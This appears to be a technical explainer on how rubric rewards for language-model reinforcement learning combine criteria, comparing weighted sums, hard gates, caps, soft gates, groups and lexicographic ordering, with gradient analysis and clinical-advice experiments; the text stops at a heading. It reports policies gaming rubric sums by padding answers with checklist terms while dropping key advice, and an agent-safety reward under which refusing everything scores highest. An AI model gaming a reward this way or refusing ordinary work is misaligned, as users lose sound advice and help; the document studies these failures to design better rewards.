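# Veto items and hard gates in rubric rewards for language models

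## Rubric rewards and the forms a veto can take

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling responses from it, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and each sampled response is a *rollout*. In mathematics and programming, a short program can score a response by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Medical advice and most other things people ask a chatbot for can't be checked this way. For these, developers use a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often with weights, and a second language model, the *judge*, which decides whether a response meets each criterion.

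The training algorithm needs a single reward per response, so a rule has to turn the list of verdicts into one number. The usual rule adds them up, which lets a response fail the most important criterion and make up the points on easier ones. A *veto*, or *gate*, prevents this by zeroing, capping or scaling down the reward for the whole response when it fails a critical criterion (a *gated item*). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the judge and the combining rule as separate components of a training system. This kind of veto is part of the combining rule, so the verdicts can stay the same.

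### From a list of verdicts to a reward

Later work often starts from the setup in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's prompts describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A language model wrote the rubric using a reference answer. The rubric's seven items include applying the right formula, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), recommending a safe first dose of about 150 mEq, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. During training, the policy, a seven-billion-parameter model, writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge scores each response against that prompt's rubric.

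A judge can take the criteria one at a time. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) prints a prompt for this: the judge sees the user's request, the response and one criterion, and must reply with a single word, PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. Where a criterion describes a mistake, the encoding flips, so that avoiding the mistake counts as 1. Write $v_i \in \{0,1\}$ for the verdict on criterion $i$ and $w_i > 0$ for its weight. The reward is then the normalized weighted sum

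$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the linear sum as still the default, and distinguishes the weights, which set how much each criterion contributes, from the aggregation rule, which determines how the contributions combine.

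In *implicit aggregation*, the alternative that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge reads the whole list with its importance labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge is told to consider all the criteria holistically, so whether a failed critical item forces a low rating depends on its judgment rather than on a fixed formula. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest overall results in their experiments. They found fixed weighted sums brittle, though easier to control and interpret. They tested only these two rules, so their results don't show how either would compare with a veto.

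To turn rewards into changes in the policy, Gunjal and colleagues use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

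*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group, so adding 0.1 to every reward leaves them unchanged.

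### How a sum lets a failure through

Suppose a rubric has one critical item of weight 0.4 and three minor items of weight 0.2 each. Response A passes the critical item and one minor item, while Response B fails the critical item and passes all three minor ones.

- A earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.
- B earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The two get the same advantage, so the update doesn't push the policy towards A over B. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this *compensation*: a response that misses a critical criterion recovers the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

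Under the bicarbonate rubric, a response can fail to give the safe dose and still earn most of the reward. Gunjal and colleagues assigned weights by category in their explicit runs, from 1.0 for the most important criteria down to 0.3 for the least, so the rubric's seven items add up to 5.3 points. A response that meets every item except the safe dose, which is in the top category, gets 4.3 points, for a reward of 0.81. Yet under the instructions for writing the rubric, a response that lacks an item in that category is invalid.

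A designer could raise the critical item's weight. If that item weighs 0.7 in the small example and the minor ones weigh 0.1 each, A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.3. An item with more than half the total weight always outweighs the rest combined. But a rubric can have only one such item, and many rubrics have several criteria that someone considers indispensable. B also still earns reward for its minor items.

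### Five ways to write a veto

A *hard gate* multiplies the sum by a switch:

$$r = G \cdot S, \qquad G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every gated item passes,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A keeps its 0.6 and B gets 0. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) applies this rule to simulated emergency-medicine tasks. The reward is the plain average of all the pass-or-fail criteria, or zero if a safety-critical one fails. Models routinely satisfy 10 of 11 criteria and get zero, when the average alone would have been 0.91.

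*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses the same gate. Most of its single-turn tasks give the main answer a weight of 0.4, so without the gate an attempt that got everything right except the main answer would earn 0.6, as B does. Both papers use the rule to test models, and neither reports training a model on it.

The gated item can also be a test rather than a judge's opinion. In a machining task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark, the tool path must pass a collision check before the shape of the part earns any credit.

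A *cap* is gentler. It sets an upper limit $c$ on what a failing response can earn:

$$r = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the gated item passes,} \\ \min(S, c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $c = 0.3$, A keeps 0.6 and B drops to 0.3. A response that passes only the critical item earns 0.4, so the limit must be below that for B to rank lower. With $c = 0.5$, B would get 0.5 and still beat that response.

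Caps let a designer match the penalty to the seriousness of the failure. *UniClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, sets several caps, including 0.30 for ignoring the task's core restriction on sources and 0.85 if only minor files or logs are missing. In *Vision2Code*, Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) ask models to recreate an image by writing code, and a judge grades the result in four categories. If either of the two most important categories falls below a threshold, the overall score is capped. They also used this score to select examples for fine-tuning, so the cap affected training through the choice of data, not as a reward.

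Some designers have the judge apply a cap. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge to score a criterion no higher than 40 if a core factual claim is false, on a scale where 100 means near-ideal fulfilment. The cap applies only to that criterion, so other criteria can still make up the loss.

A *soft gate* keeps the multiplication but lets the multiplier take any value between 0 and 1:

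$$r = g \cdot S,$$

where $g$ is a graded score for the critical quality. Say the judge grades A at 1 and B, which made a partial attempt, at 0.3. A keeps 0.6 and B gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

A designer can also take the critical item out of the sum and use it only as the multiplier. The sum is then the share of minor items passed, which is one third for A and 1 for B, so the rewards become 0.33 and 0.30. If the judge had graded B at 0.4 on the critical item, B would have won. With this kind of soft gate, minor items can still make up for a low grade on the critical item, but less easily.

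A *conjunctive group* puts the all-or-nothing rule on a set of criteria. The group earns its weight only if every member holds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* divides a rubric into groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, gives each the summed weight $W_k$ of its members, and defines

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} v_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Suppose the critical item and the first minor item form a group of weight 0.6, and the other two minor items stand alone. If A's one minor item is the first, A completes the group and earns 0.6, while B loses the group and earns 0.4 from the other two items. If A's minor item is the second, A also loses the group and earns 0.2, less than B. Grouping prevents only the items in the same group from making up for a missed critical item, and it can penalize a response that meets the critical item but misses a minor one grouped with it. The result therefore depends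 heavily on which items are grouped together. The reward is still a sum across groups, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* states explicitly that grouping reduces the number of units that can compensate for one another but does not end compensation.

*Lexicographic ordering* drops the exchange rate between criteria altogether. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Let $v_c$ be the verdict on the critical item and $M$ the weighted sum of the minor ones. Then

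$$A \succ B \quad \text{if } v_c(A) > v_c(B), \text{ or if } v_c(A) = v_c(B) \text{ and } M(A) > M(B).$$

A has the pair (1, 0.2) and B has the pair (0, 0.6). A ranks higher because its first entry is larger, so B's 0.6 doesn't affect the comparison. The 0.6 would still rank B above a response that failed everything, whereas a hard gate gives both B and that response zero.

GRPO needs numerical rewards rather than a ranking, so the order has to be converted into numbers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, fixed weights preserve the order if each criterion outweighs all the criteria below it combined, as in the 0.7 and 0.1 example. With finely graded scores, no fixed set of weights can guarantee the order. A lead of 0.01 on a criterion of weight 0.7 adds only 0.007 to the reward, and a single minor item of weight 0.1 can outweigh that.

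### When a penalty amounts to a veto

Many rubrics contain negative weights. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), for example, uses positive weights to reward desirable events and negative ones to penalize violations. Even a large negative weight is usually not a veto.

Suppose the rule subtracts a penalty $P$ from the sum whenever the critical item fails, so that $r = S - P$. With $P = 0.3$, B gets 0.3, and passing another item worth 0.3 would bring it level with A again. With $P = 1$, B gets −0.4, below the 0.4 that a response earns for the critical item alone, and no response that fails the critical item can outscore one that passes it. But B still scores higher than a response that failed everything and got −1, because each minor item adds as much to the reward as before. A hard gate would give both responses 0. GRPO preserves the difference between them under the penalty, because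 the advantage depends on the gaps between rewards, not their signs.

A floor at zero changes the picture:

$$r = \max(0, S - P).$$

If $P$ is at least as large as the highest sum a failing response can reach (0.6 in the example), every failing response gets the floor reward, and the formula gives the same rewards as a hard gate. Rupawalla's code for the single-turn tasks subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and then applies the floor. This is equivalent to a hard gate because the weighted fraction never exceeds 1.

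With a smaller penalty, the floor has very little effect. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives an outright error minus half the item's points and keeps the total from falling below zero. On a rubric of seven equally weighted criteria, a response that meets six and makes one such error still scores 78.6 out of 100, even if the error is dangerous.

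The equivalence also assumes that the penalty and the floor act on the whole reward, which not all designs do. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, a confirmed violation of certain items removes the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, has what it calls non-negotiable criteria, but violating one gives a penalty score only to the dimension (the group of related criteria) that contains it. That dimension is then averaged with the others by weight, so good scores in other dimensions can make up for part of the loss.

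## What a gate does to the learning signal

A hard gate in a benchmark only changes how models rank, but in training it also determines which responses the policy can learn from. The gate has the most influence when the policy passes it some of the time. If no response passes, the reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, and if every response passes, the gate has no effect.

### Two terms in the gradient

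Recall the hard gate $r = gS$, a pass-or-fail switch $g$ times the weighted sum $S$. Failing responses contribute zero, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = P(g=1)\cdot \mathbb{E}[S \mid g=1].$$

Write $p$ for the pass rate and $m$ for the mean score among passing responses. Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, and the product rule gives that direction:

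$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r] = m\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla m.$$

The term $m\,\nabla p$ pushes the policy to pass the gate more often. It grows with $m$, because passing earns more reward when the passing responses are otherwise good. The term $p\,\nabla m$ pushes the policy to improve the responses that pass, and it shrinks as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of 5%, it has a twentieth of the weight it would have if every response passed. The formula doesn't include the quality of failing responses.

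Under a plain sum, the critical item has a fixed weight $w_c$ and the minor items add up to a score $M$. The gradient of the expected reward is $w_c\,\nabla p + \nabla \mathbb{E}[M]$, where $p$ is the probability of passing the critical item. The weights on the two terms don't depend on how well the policy is doing, and a minor item counts the same whether or not the response passes the critical item.

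A very low pass rate is also hard to move. Suppose the pass rate $p$ depends on a single parameter $\theta$ through the logistic curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but only about 0.05 at 5%.

GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in eight passes and earns any positive reward, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A rare pass therefore has a large effect, but groups with no passes are the bigger problem.

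### One group of eight under a sum and under a gate

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for a prompt that uses the small rubric from the previous section (0.4 for the critical item, 0.2 for each of the three minor ones). The table gives their advantages when no rollout passes the critical item, when only rollouts 4 and 7 pass it, and when all eight do. Each rollout's verdicts on the minor items are the same in all three cases.

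| Rollout | Minor items passed | None pass: sum | None pass: gate | 4 and 7 pass: sum | 4 and 7 pass: gate | All pass: sum or gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.34 | 0 | +0.82 | −0.54 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | +1.34 | 0 | +0.82 | −0.54 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.45 | 0 | +1.63 | +2.33 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
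| 7 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | 0 | +0.90 | −1.34 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.63 | −0.54 | −1.34 |

When none of the eight responses pass the gate, they all get a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no gradient. This is called a *zero-variance group*. Without the gate, the sum of the item scores would still have taught the policy something about the minor items.

When all eight pass, the gate multiplies every reward by 1, so the advantages are the same as under the sum.

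When only rollouts 4 and 7 pass the critical item, the gate makes rollouts 1 and 2 less likely, even though they pass every minor item and the sum would have made them more likely. Rollout 7 passes only the critical item, and its advantage rises from 0 under the sum to +0.90 under the gate. The six rollouts that fail the critical item all get the same advantage, so only the difference between rollouts 4 and 7 still provides a learning signal for the minor items.

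### How often no rollout passes

If each rollout passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains no pass is $(1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, that is 66% at a pass rate of 5% and 6% at a pass rate of 30%. (The next section gives a measured share of identical-reward groups from clinical training.)

When a response must pass several independent gates, their pass rates multiply. If rollouts pass each of five gates 80% of the time, 33% pass all five, and only 4% of groups of eight have no passing rollout. If they pass each gate 50% of the time, 3% pass all five, and 78% of groups have no passing rollout. Doubling the group size to 16 only lowers that to 60%.

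Real gates are rarely independent. A careful response tends to pass several at once, which raises the joint pass rate. In the extreme case, the same half of the responses passes all five gates, and the joint rate is 50% instead of the 3% that independent gates would give.

Because $(1-p)^8$ is convex in $p$, uneven pass rates across prompts can only raise the share of groups with no passing rollout above the figure for the average pass rate. For example, if every prompt has a 30% pass rate, about 6% of groups have no passing rollout. That share rises to 70% if the policy always passes on 30% of the prompts and never passes on the rest, even though the average pass rate is still 30%.

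*RUBAS* compares a graded rubric reward with an all-or-nothing reward for AI agents. For a harmful request, the all-or-nothing "Rule" baseline gives a reward of 1 only if the agent finishes, refuses and calls no tools, and 0 otherwise. After training with this baseline, GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the three models tested, scored 0% on a test of ordinary tool use. Two more runs with different random seeds also failed, but the model still worked after training with the graded reward. Qwen3-8B trained successfully with both rewards, but the graded one lowered its average risk score to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for the rule.

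This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating, because the two rewards also check different things. Harmful requests make up 85% of the training set, so a policy that refuses everything and never calls a tool gets the maximum reward under the rule on most of the data. That could explain the collapse even if passing rollouts weren't scarce.

### Criteria that every rollout fails or passes

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often all the rollouts in a group get the same verdict on a criterion. It trained Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight rollouts per prompt. All eight rollouts failed the criterion in 25.19% of the 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs (*unreachable* criteria) and passed it in 35.69% (*saturated* criteria).

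The reward was a weighted sum, so a criterion that gets the same verdict on all eight responses drops out of the advantages, whatever its weight, and the policy still learns from the rest of the rubric. If such a criterion were a hard gate, it would zero the reward for the whole group when every response failed it, and have no effect when every response passed. A gate placed on a random criterion would therefore have wiped out the group's learning signal or had no effect about 61% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because designers don't choose gated items at random.

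Drawing more samples doesn't help much. With the untrained model, 64 further samples produced a passing response for only 21% of the unreachable criteria. In a separate check on 100 such pairs, 1.13% of fresh responses passed. If every unreachable criterion had that pass rate, 64 samples would have produced a passing response for about half of them, so the actual rates must be very uneven, with most close to zero.

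Yet the model could usually do what was missing. Adding the criterion to the prompt raised the pass rate on those 100 pairs from 1.13% to 91.25%, while generic instructions raised it to just 3.38%. The remedy in *RuACT* uses this gap:

1. The training code adds up to three unreachable criteria to the prompt, choosing the ones with the largest weights, and a frozen copy of the policy writes a guided response.
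2. The code checks whether the guided response earns a higher total reward than every ordinary rollout.
3. If it does, the policy learns to match the frozen copy's next-word probabilities along the text of the best ordinary rollout. The frozen copy sees the added criteria and the policy doesn't, so the policy learns to act on them without being told. This kind of training is called *distillation*.

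The check matters because a response can meet one criterion at the expense of others. Only 44.86% of the guided responses passed it. Under a hard gate, the check would be easier to pass in a group where all eight ordinary rollouts fail the gate, since they would all score zero and any guided response with a positive reward would beat them. But with all eight tied at zero, there would be no "best" ordinary rollout to train on, so a designer would have to choose one by its score before the gate.

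For saturated criteria, a language model writes narrower "child" criteria. Up to three that separate the current rollouts enter the reward, with half of the parent's weight. A gated item that every rollout passes doesn't need child criteria, since the policy already does what the gate requires. They would be more useful for the minor items, where a uniform pass can hide differences in quality.

A criterion that had been unreachable at the start counted as recovered if, after 200 training steps, any of eight rollouts written without hints met it. Of 931 such criteria, the full method recovered 42.86% and ordinary GRPO recovered 35.02%. The GRPO result suggests that a policy can learn a missing behavior while it learns from the rest of the rubric. A hard gate on the missing criterion would block this on that prompt, although the policy could still apply what it learned from other prompts.

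### Good passages in a vetoed response

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so in the mixed group above, the −0.54 for rollouts 1 and 2 applies both to the passages that failed the critical item and to those that met the minor ones. This hinders exploration. If only those two rollouts found a useful way to meet a minor item, training makes that approach rarer, and later groups may not contain it at all.

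Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CriPO* that even a weighted sum can discourage responses that meet a criterion. In one of their examples, four rollouts are scored on four criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points. The rollouts earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points, which gives advantages of +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Only the two rollouts that earn 4 points meet the third criterion, and training discourages both because their advantages are negative.

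They call a criterion *suppressed* if the advantages of the rollouts that meet it add up to less than zero, or if the sum is exactly zero and no more than half the group meets the criterion.

The same test shows how a gate can add to the problem. Suppose only rollouts 1 and 2 in the group of eight meet a particular minor item. Their advantages add up to +1.63 under the sum and −1.08 under the gate, so with the gate, training suppresses the item instead of encouraging it.

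In experiments without a gate, Xia and colleagues found suppressed criteria on over 25% of prompts throughout Qwen3-4B's medical training, and on 5.7% to 8.1% of science prompts across two model sizes. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation*, put the medical figure above 57%, also without a gate. The definition of suppression is nearly the same in both versions, so the estimate seems sensitive to other details of the set-up.

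Their method for restoring credit, also called CriPO, works on individual tokens (words or pieces of words):

1. It takes a rollout with a negative advantage and lists the suppressed criteria that the rollout meets.
2. It asks the same model to revise the response by changing or deleting the parts that meet those criteria.
3. It goes through the original response and looks up the probability that the model, under this instruction, gives to each token. A probability below 0.1 marks a token that the model would want to remove, which suggests that the token helped to meet the criterion.
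4. It changes the advantage of up to ten such tokens. If each of the listed criteria also has support from a rollout with a positive advantage, the new value is 0, which stops the penalty. Otherwise it is +0.1, a slight encouragement.

The rest of the response keeps its negative advantage. This correction raised the average score over five medical and scientific benchmarks from 62.1 to 63.6 on Qwen3-4B and from 47.7 to 48.3 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. When Xia and colleagues picked the same number of tokens at random, the score on the medical training benchmark fell from 63.1 to 61.6, about the same as with no correction (61.4). Choosing the right tokens therefore seems to matter, even though 44.3% of the tokens the correction selected were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting.

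The correction only acts on rollouts with a negative advantage, so it does nothing for a suppressed criterion when all the rollouts that meet it have an advantage of zero. Xia and colleagues describe this as a theoretical corner case and didn't see it in the runs they examined. But with a hard gate, it would happen whenever no rollout in a group passes and a few meet some minor item.

CriPO has a second component that could help in those groups. For criteria that no rollout meets, it distills from a copy of the model that sees the unmet criteria, much as *RuACT* later did. This distillation doesn't depend on differences in reward. It gets stronger as more of the rollouts have non-negative advantages, and it would be twice its base strength in a group where every advantage is zero.

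### Partial credit, resampling, hints and a later start

A simpler way to restore a gradient is to give failing responses some reward, up to a cap. With a cap of 0.3, the group with no passing rollout gets rewards of 0.3 for rollouts 1 to 4, 0.2 for 5 and 6, and 0 for 7 and 8, which give advantages of +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The policy can learn from the group again, although the cap removes the difference in reward between passing two minor items and passing three.

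Multiplying failing scores by 0.3 would preserve their order and keep them all below the passing scores. The best failing response would earn 0.18, compared with 0.4 for passing the critical item alone. In the mixed group, rollouts 4 and 7 would get advantages of +2.34 and +0.71, and the failing ones would range from −0.18 to −0.92.

When every rollout in a group fails the gate, GRPO cancels the multiplier that shrinks their rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the small differences back up, so the advantages are the same as under a plain sum, from +1.34 to −1.34. A multiplier of 0.01 would have practically the same effect. A designer who wants to give failing responses only a little credit would therefore be training on the minor items at full strength in the groups where the gate is hardest to pass.

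Whether to give partial credit to responses that fail a gate depends on the gate. If the minor items are steps towards the critical one, as with partial progress on a calculation, learning them should make a pass more likely. If the gate forbids something, such as instructions for causing harm, partial credit can teach the policy to write a more complete and better organized version of the forbidden answer. A hard gate makes more sense there, even if it leaves some groups with no learning signal.

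Another option is to discard zero-variance groups and sample new ones. *RuACT* compared this with ordinary GRPO under a weighted sum. Resampling raised the average over two medical benchmarks from 45.59 to 47.78, close to the full method's 48.23.

Resampling takes more rollouts when the reward has a gate. At a pass rate of 5%, about a third of groups contain a passing rollout, so the trainer has to sample about three groups to get one it can use. With five independent gates that each pass 50% of rollouts, it has to sample four or five. Resampling also shifts training towards prompts where the policy already passes sometimes, and leaves out prompts where it never passes.

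Hints can produce passing rollouts on those prompts. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) use the rubric as a source of hints while the policy writes its rollouts. Within each group, the policy writes one rollout with the whole rubric, one with none of it, and the rest with some of it. Their method, RuscaRL, then withdraws the hints, and on the schedule that worked best, they stay almost complete for the first 16% of training and are nearly gone by 24%. The update treats each response as an answer to the original prompt, without the hints.

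On a 500-question medical test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 56.4 after this training and 52.0 after ordinary rubric training. It scored only 36.8 when the full rubric stayed in every prompt throughout training, so the method depends on withdrawing the rubric.

Other groups found smaller gains from RuscaRL. On Qwen3-4B, Xia and colleagues measured an average of 71.2 for RuscaRL and 69.1 for GRPO. Across their settings, RuscaRL took 27.5 hours to train and GRPO took 17.4. *RuACT* reports 56.79 for RuscaRL and 56.52 for GRPO, with RuscaRL slightly behind on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. All these comparisons used weighted sums.

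Hints might help more with a gate, because a single pass is enough to give a learning signal to a group that otherwise has none. Eight rollouts with a 1.13% pass rate have a 9% chance of producing at least one pass. If naming the gated item raises the pass rate to 91%, as in the check on 100 pairs, one hinted rollout is more likely to produce a pass than all eight unhinted ones together. RuscaRL picks which criteria to show from the whole rubric, so a designer would want to make sure it always includes the gated items.

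Xia and colleagues object that hinted rollouts train the policy on text it wouldn't have produced by itself. Each word follows from a passage written with help that the policy won't have when people use it.

A designer could also train with a sum first and switch the gate on later. With groups of eight, a reasonable point to switch is a pass rate of 25%, when one group in ten has no passing rollout. Deciding this prompt by prompt would be better, since a good average can hide prompts where the policy never passes.

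Delaying the gate has risks too. While the reward is still a sum, the policy can learn to make up for failing the critical item by satisfying minor ones, and if the two conflict, the pass rate may never reach the threshold. The policy's responses also become less varied during training, as Xia and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both saw under ordinary GRPO. By the time the gate is added, the policy may no longer sample alternatives, including those that would pass.

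### Where to put the failing value

So far a failing response has earned zero. In the small rubric this is below every passing response, because the critical item is worth 0.4. If a designer takes the critical item out of the sum and uses it only as a gate, a response that passes the gate but no minor item also earns zero. It ties with the failures, so the reward does not favor passing the gate alone over failing it. Setting the reward for failing responses slightly below zero would break the tie.

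Reward values need to be chosen more carefully when passing responses can earn negative rewards. *RUBAS* trains agents that must finish within a token limit. An unfinished attempt gets a fixed −0.5 instead of a rubric score. A finished attempt gets its rubric score, which runs from −1 to 1, minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. This penalty discourages the policy from skipping reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria.

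An unfinished attempt can therefore outscore a finished one. For harmful requests, the weights are 3.0 for safe use of tools, 2.5 for a safe response and 0.5 for safe inputs to the tools. An agent that finishes but fails every criterion in the first two categories and passes every criterion in the third gets (−3.0 − 2.5 + 0.5) / 6 = −0.83, which is lower than the score for running out of tokens.

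The missing-reasoning penalty makes this easier. If the reasoning is missing, a finished attempt with a rubric score of 0 drops to −0.6, and any rubric score under 0.1 also results in a reward below −0.5.

Ranking an unfinished attempt above a harmful one may be reasonable, but the −0.5 doesn't depend on what the agent did before it ran out of tokens. An agent that had already deleted someone's files would get the same reward as one that had done nothing. The policy has little incentive to exploit this where refusing gets a higher reward, but more on tasks where its finished attempts usually score below −0.5.

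The lowest possible reward for a finished attempt is −1.6, so only a failing value below that would always keep unfinished attempts at the bottom. Setting it that low would weaken the rest of the signal. In a group with four finished attempts at 0.4, three at 0.8 and one unfinished, a failing value of −0.5 gives the attempts at 0.8 an advantage 1.00 higher than those at 0.4. With a failing value of −2, the standard deviation more than doubles and the gap shrinks to 0.46. The attempts at 0.4 also go from slightly discouraged (−0.09) to slightly encouraged (+0.17), because the lower failing value pulls the group's mean below 0.4.

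## Clinical advice: grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained models to answer medical questions with two kinds of reward: a plain weighted sum of criteria, and one that put criteria into all-or-nothing groups. Models trained on the sum covered more of what a rubric lists but got much worse at giving the advice that physicians had agreed was essential. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of that loss. Two other rewards with no all-or-nothing rule did at least as well as grouping, so the results are stronger evidence against rewarding each criterion separately than for hard gates.

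### Coverage and appropriateness

Both of the paper's measures use *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with grading criteria for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese clinical benchmark, gives its size: 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, so one criterion can make up for another, as under the weighted sum. (The Chinese benchmark gives a response no credit unless it meets at least 10 of a case's 30 criteria.)

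*Rubric coverage* is a model's score on these conversation-specific criteria. The models didn't train on HealthBench, but its criteria resemble the checklists they did train on, so coverage shows how well they learned to do what training rewarded. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench Consensus, a separate set of 34 general criteria. OpenAI, the benchmark's developer, labels these criteria "Validated by 2+ physicians". They concern the decision that matters for the user, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

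A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62 (balanced F1, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.65 for the average physician. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) puts physicians' disagreement rate on these criteria at 22.5% overall and 25.8% for emergency referrals. A difference of one or two points in appropriateness is therefore weak evidence about clinical quality, but the main effect is far larger.

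### What happened under a weighted sum

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The medical prompts and their rubrics came from RubricHub, a public dataset. The model Doubao-mini judged the responses during training. The averages below cover three training runs with different random seeds.

With the weighted sum as the reward, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first checkpoint.

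The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In one test case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." Physicians wrote two criteria for this case. Under the first, the response must give a referral with enough urgency, without alarming the user or burying the referral in text. Under the second, it must either ask for the information it needs or say what to do in each likely situation. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both criteria.

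Judge models that were not given a rubric usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the trained model's. They compared the answers in both orders, and a comparison counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the counted comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, chose it in 94%.

But the size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19.3 under GPT-5.6-luna, but only 8.2 under Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. A policy trained to score well under one judge may score higher under related judges than under unrelated ones, so the smaller drop isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

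### Reading the incentive before training

Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. On a 100-point scale, the weighted sum responded as follows:

- Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Naming only the general topic subtracted 0.4.
- Recommending a needless, high-risk test added 0.3.
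- Deleting the most important recommendation subtracted 0.9.

A paraphrase that kept the meaning added 1.1 points, so only the first change is distinguishable from noise. An answer could score higher by mentioning one more medical term, even if it dropped its key recommendation.

In a separate version of the test, adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points. That probably explains more of the growth in length than naming terms does. The extra material is often correct, but someone with a sick child has to read through it to find out whether to go to hospital.

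The paper explains this by how difficult each criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink water can carry the same weight as a correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care, and where). When it does, the reminder is the easier way to raise the reward, because the model can produce it almost every time and the correct decision only sometimes.

### How ProRubric groups a checklist

The paper's alternative, *ProRubric*, rewrites each rubric once, before training:

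1. A language model divides the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. In triage these are ruling out emergencies, working out which tests the patient needs, and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the response fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
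3. Each group gets the summed weight of its criteria.

During training, the judge returns one pass-or-fail verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria fall into four groups: recognizing a possible emergency (weight 59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the examination and tests (36), and communicating clearly (20). A response fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation, or leaves out the advice not to eat or drink.

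The total weight is 233, so a response that fails the emergency group but passes the other three earns 174/233, or 0.75. A response that handles the emergency correctly but fails the group on causes earns at most 0.49. The causes group weighs twice as much as the emergency group because its criteria had more total weight in the original checklist, regardless of which group a doctor would consider more urgent. A hard gate on the emergency group would give zero to any response that fails it.

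### What one more criterion is worth

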